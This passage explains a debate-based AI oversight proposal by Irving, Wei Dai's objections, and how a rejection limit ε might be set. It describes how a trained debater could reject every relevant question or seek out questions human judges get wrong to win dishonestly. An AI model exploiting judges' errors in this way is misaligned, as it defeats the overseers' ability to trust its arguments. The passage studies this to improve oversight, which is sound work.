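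A full list of rejected questions would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking that copy, separately for each question, whether to reject it. Testing the copy on random questions can show whether it rejects too many. But the copy would need to have worked out much of its strategy in advance.

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes answer more accurately, which would help to estimate the error rate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. He conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε near the highest value at which the system still makes progress, and human error rates may well be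 higher than that.

Dai also doubted that many claims have an argument robust enough to win. In an analogy, Dai replaces the human with an oracle that knows which computer programs eventually stop. In a debate about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could reject all of the relevant ones. Irving's reply doesn't address this.

The objection depends on which questions count toward the limit. If ε is 1% of a million possible questions, Bob can reject 10,000, which could easily include all 500 that bear on the claim. If the limit applies only to those 500, he can reject just five. The narrower limit gives Alice a fair chance, but it assumes that people are wrong about at most five of the 500. That is a much stronger assumption, because trained debaters may seek out the questions people get wrong. Developers can see which questions trained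 debaters ask, but they would still have to find out how often the human answers to those questions are wrong.
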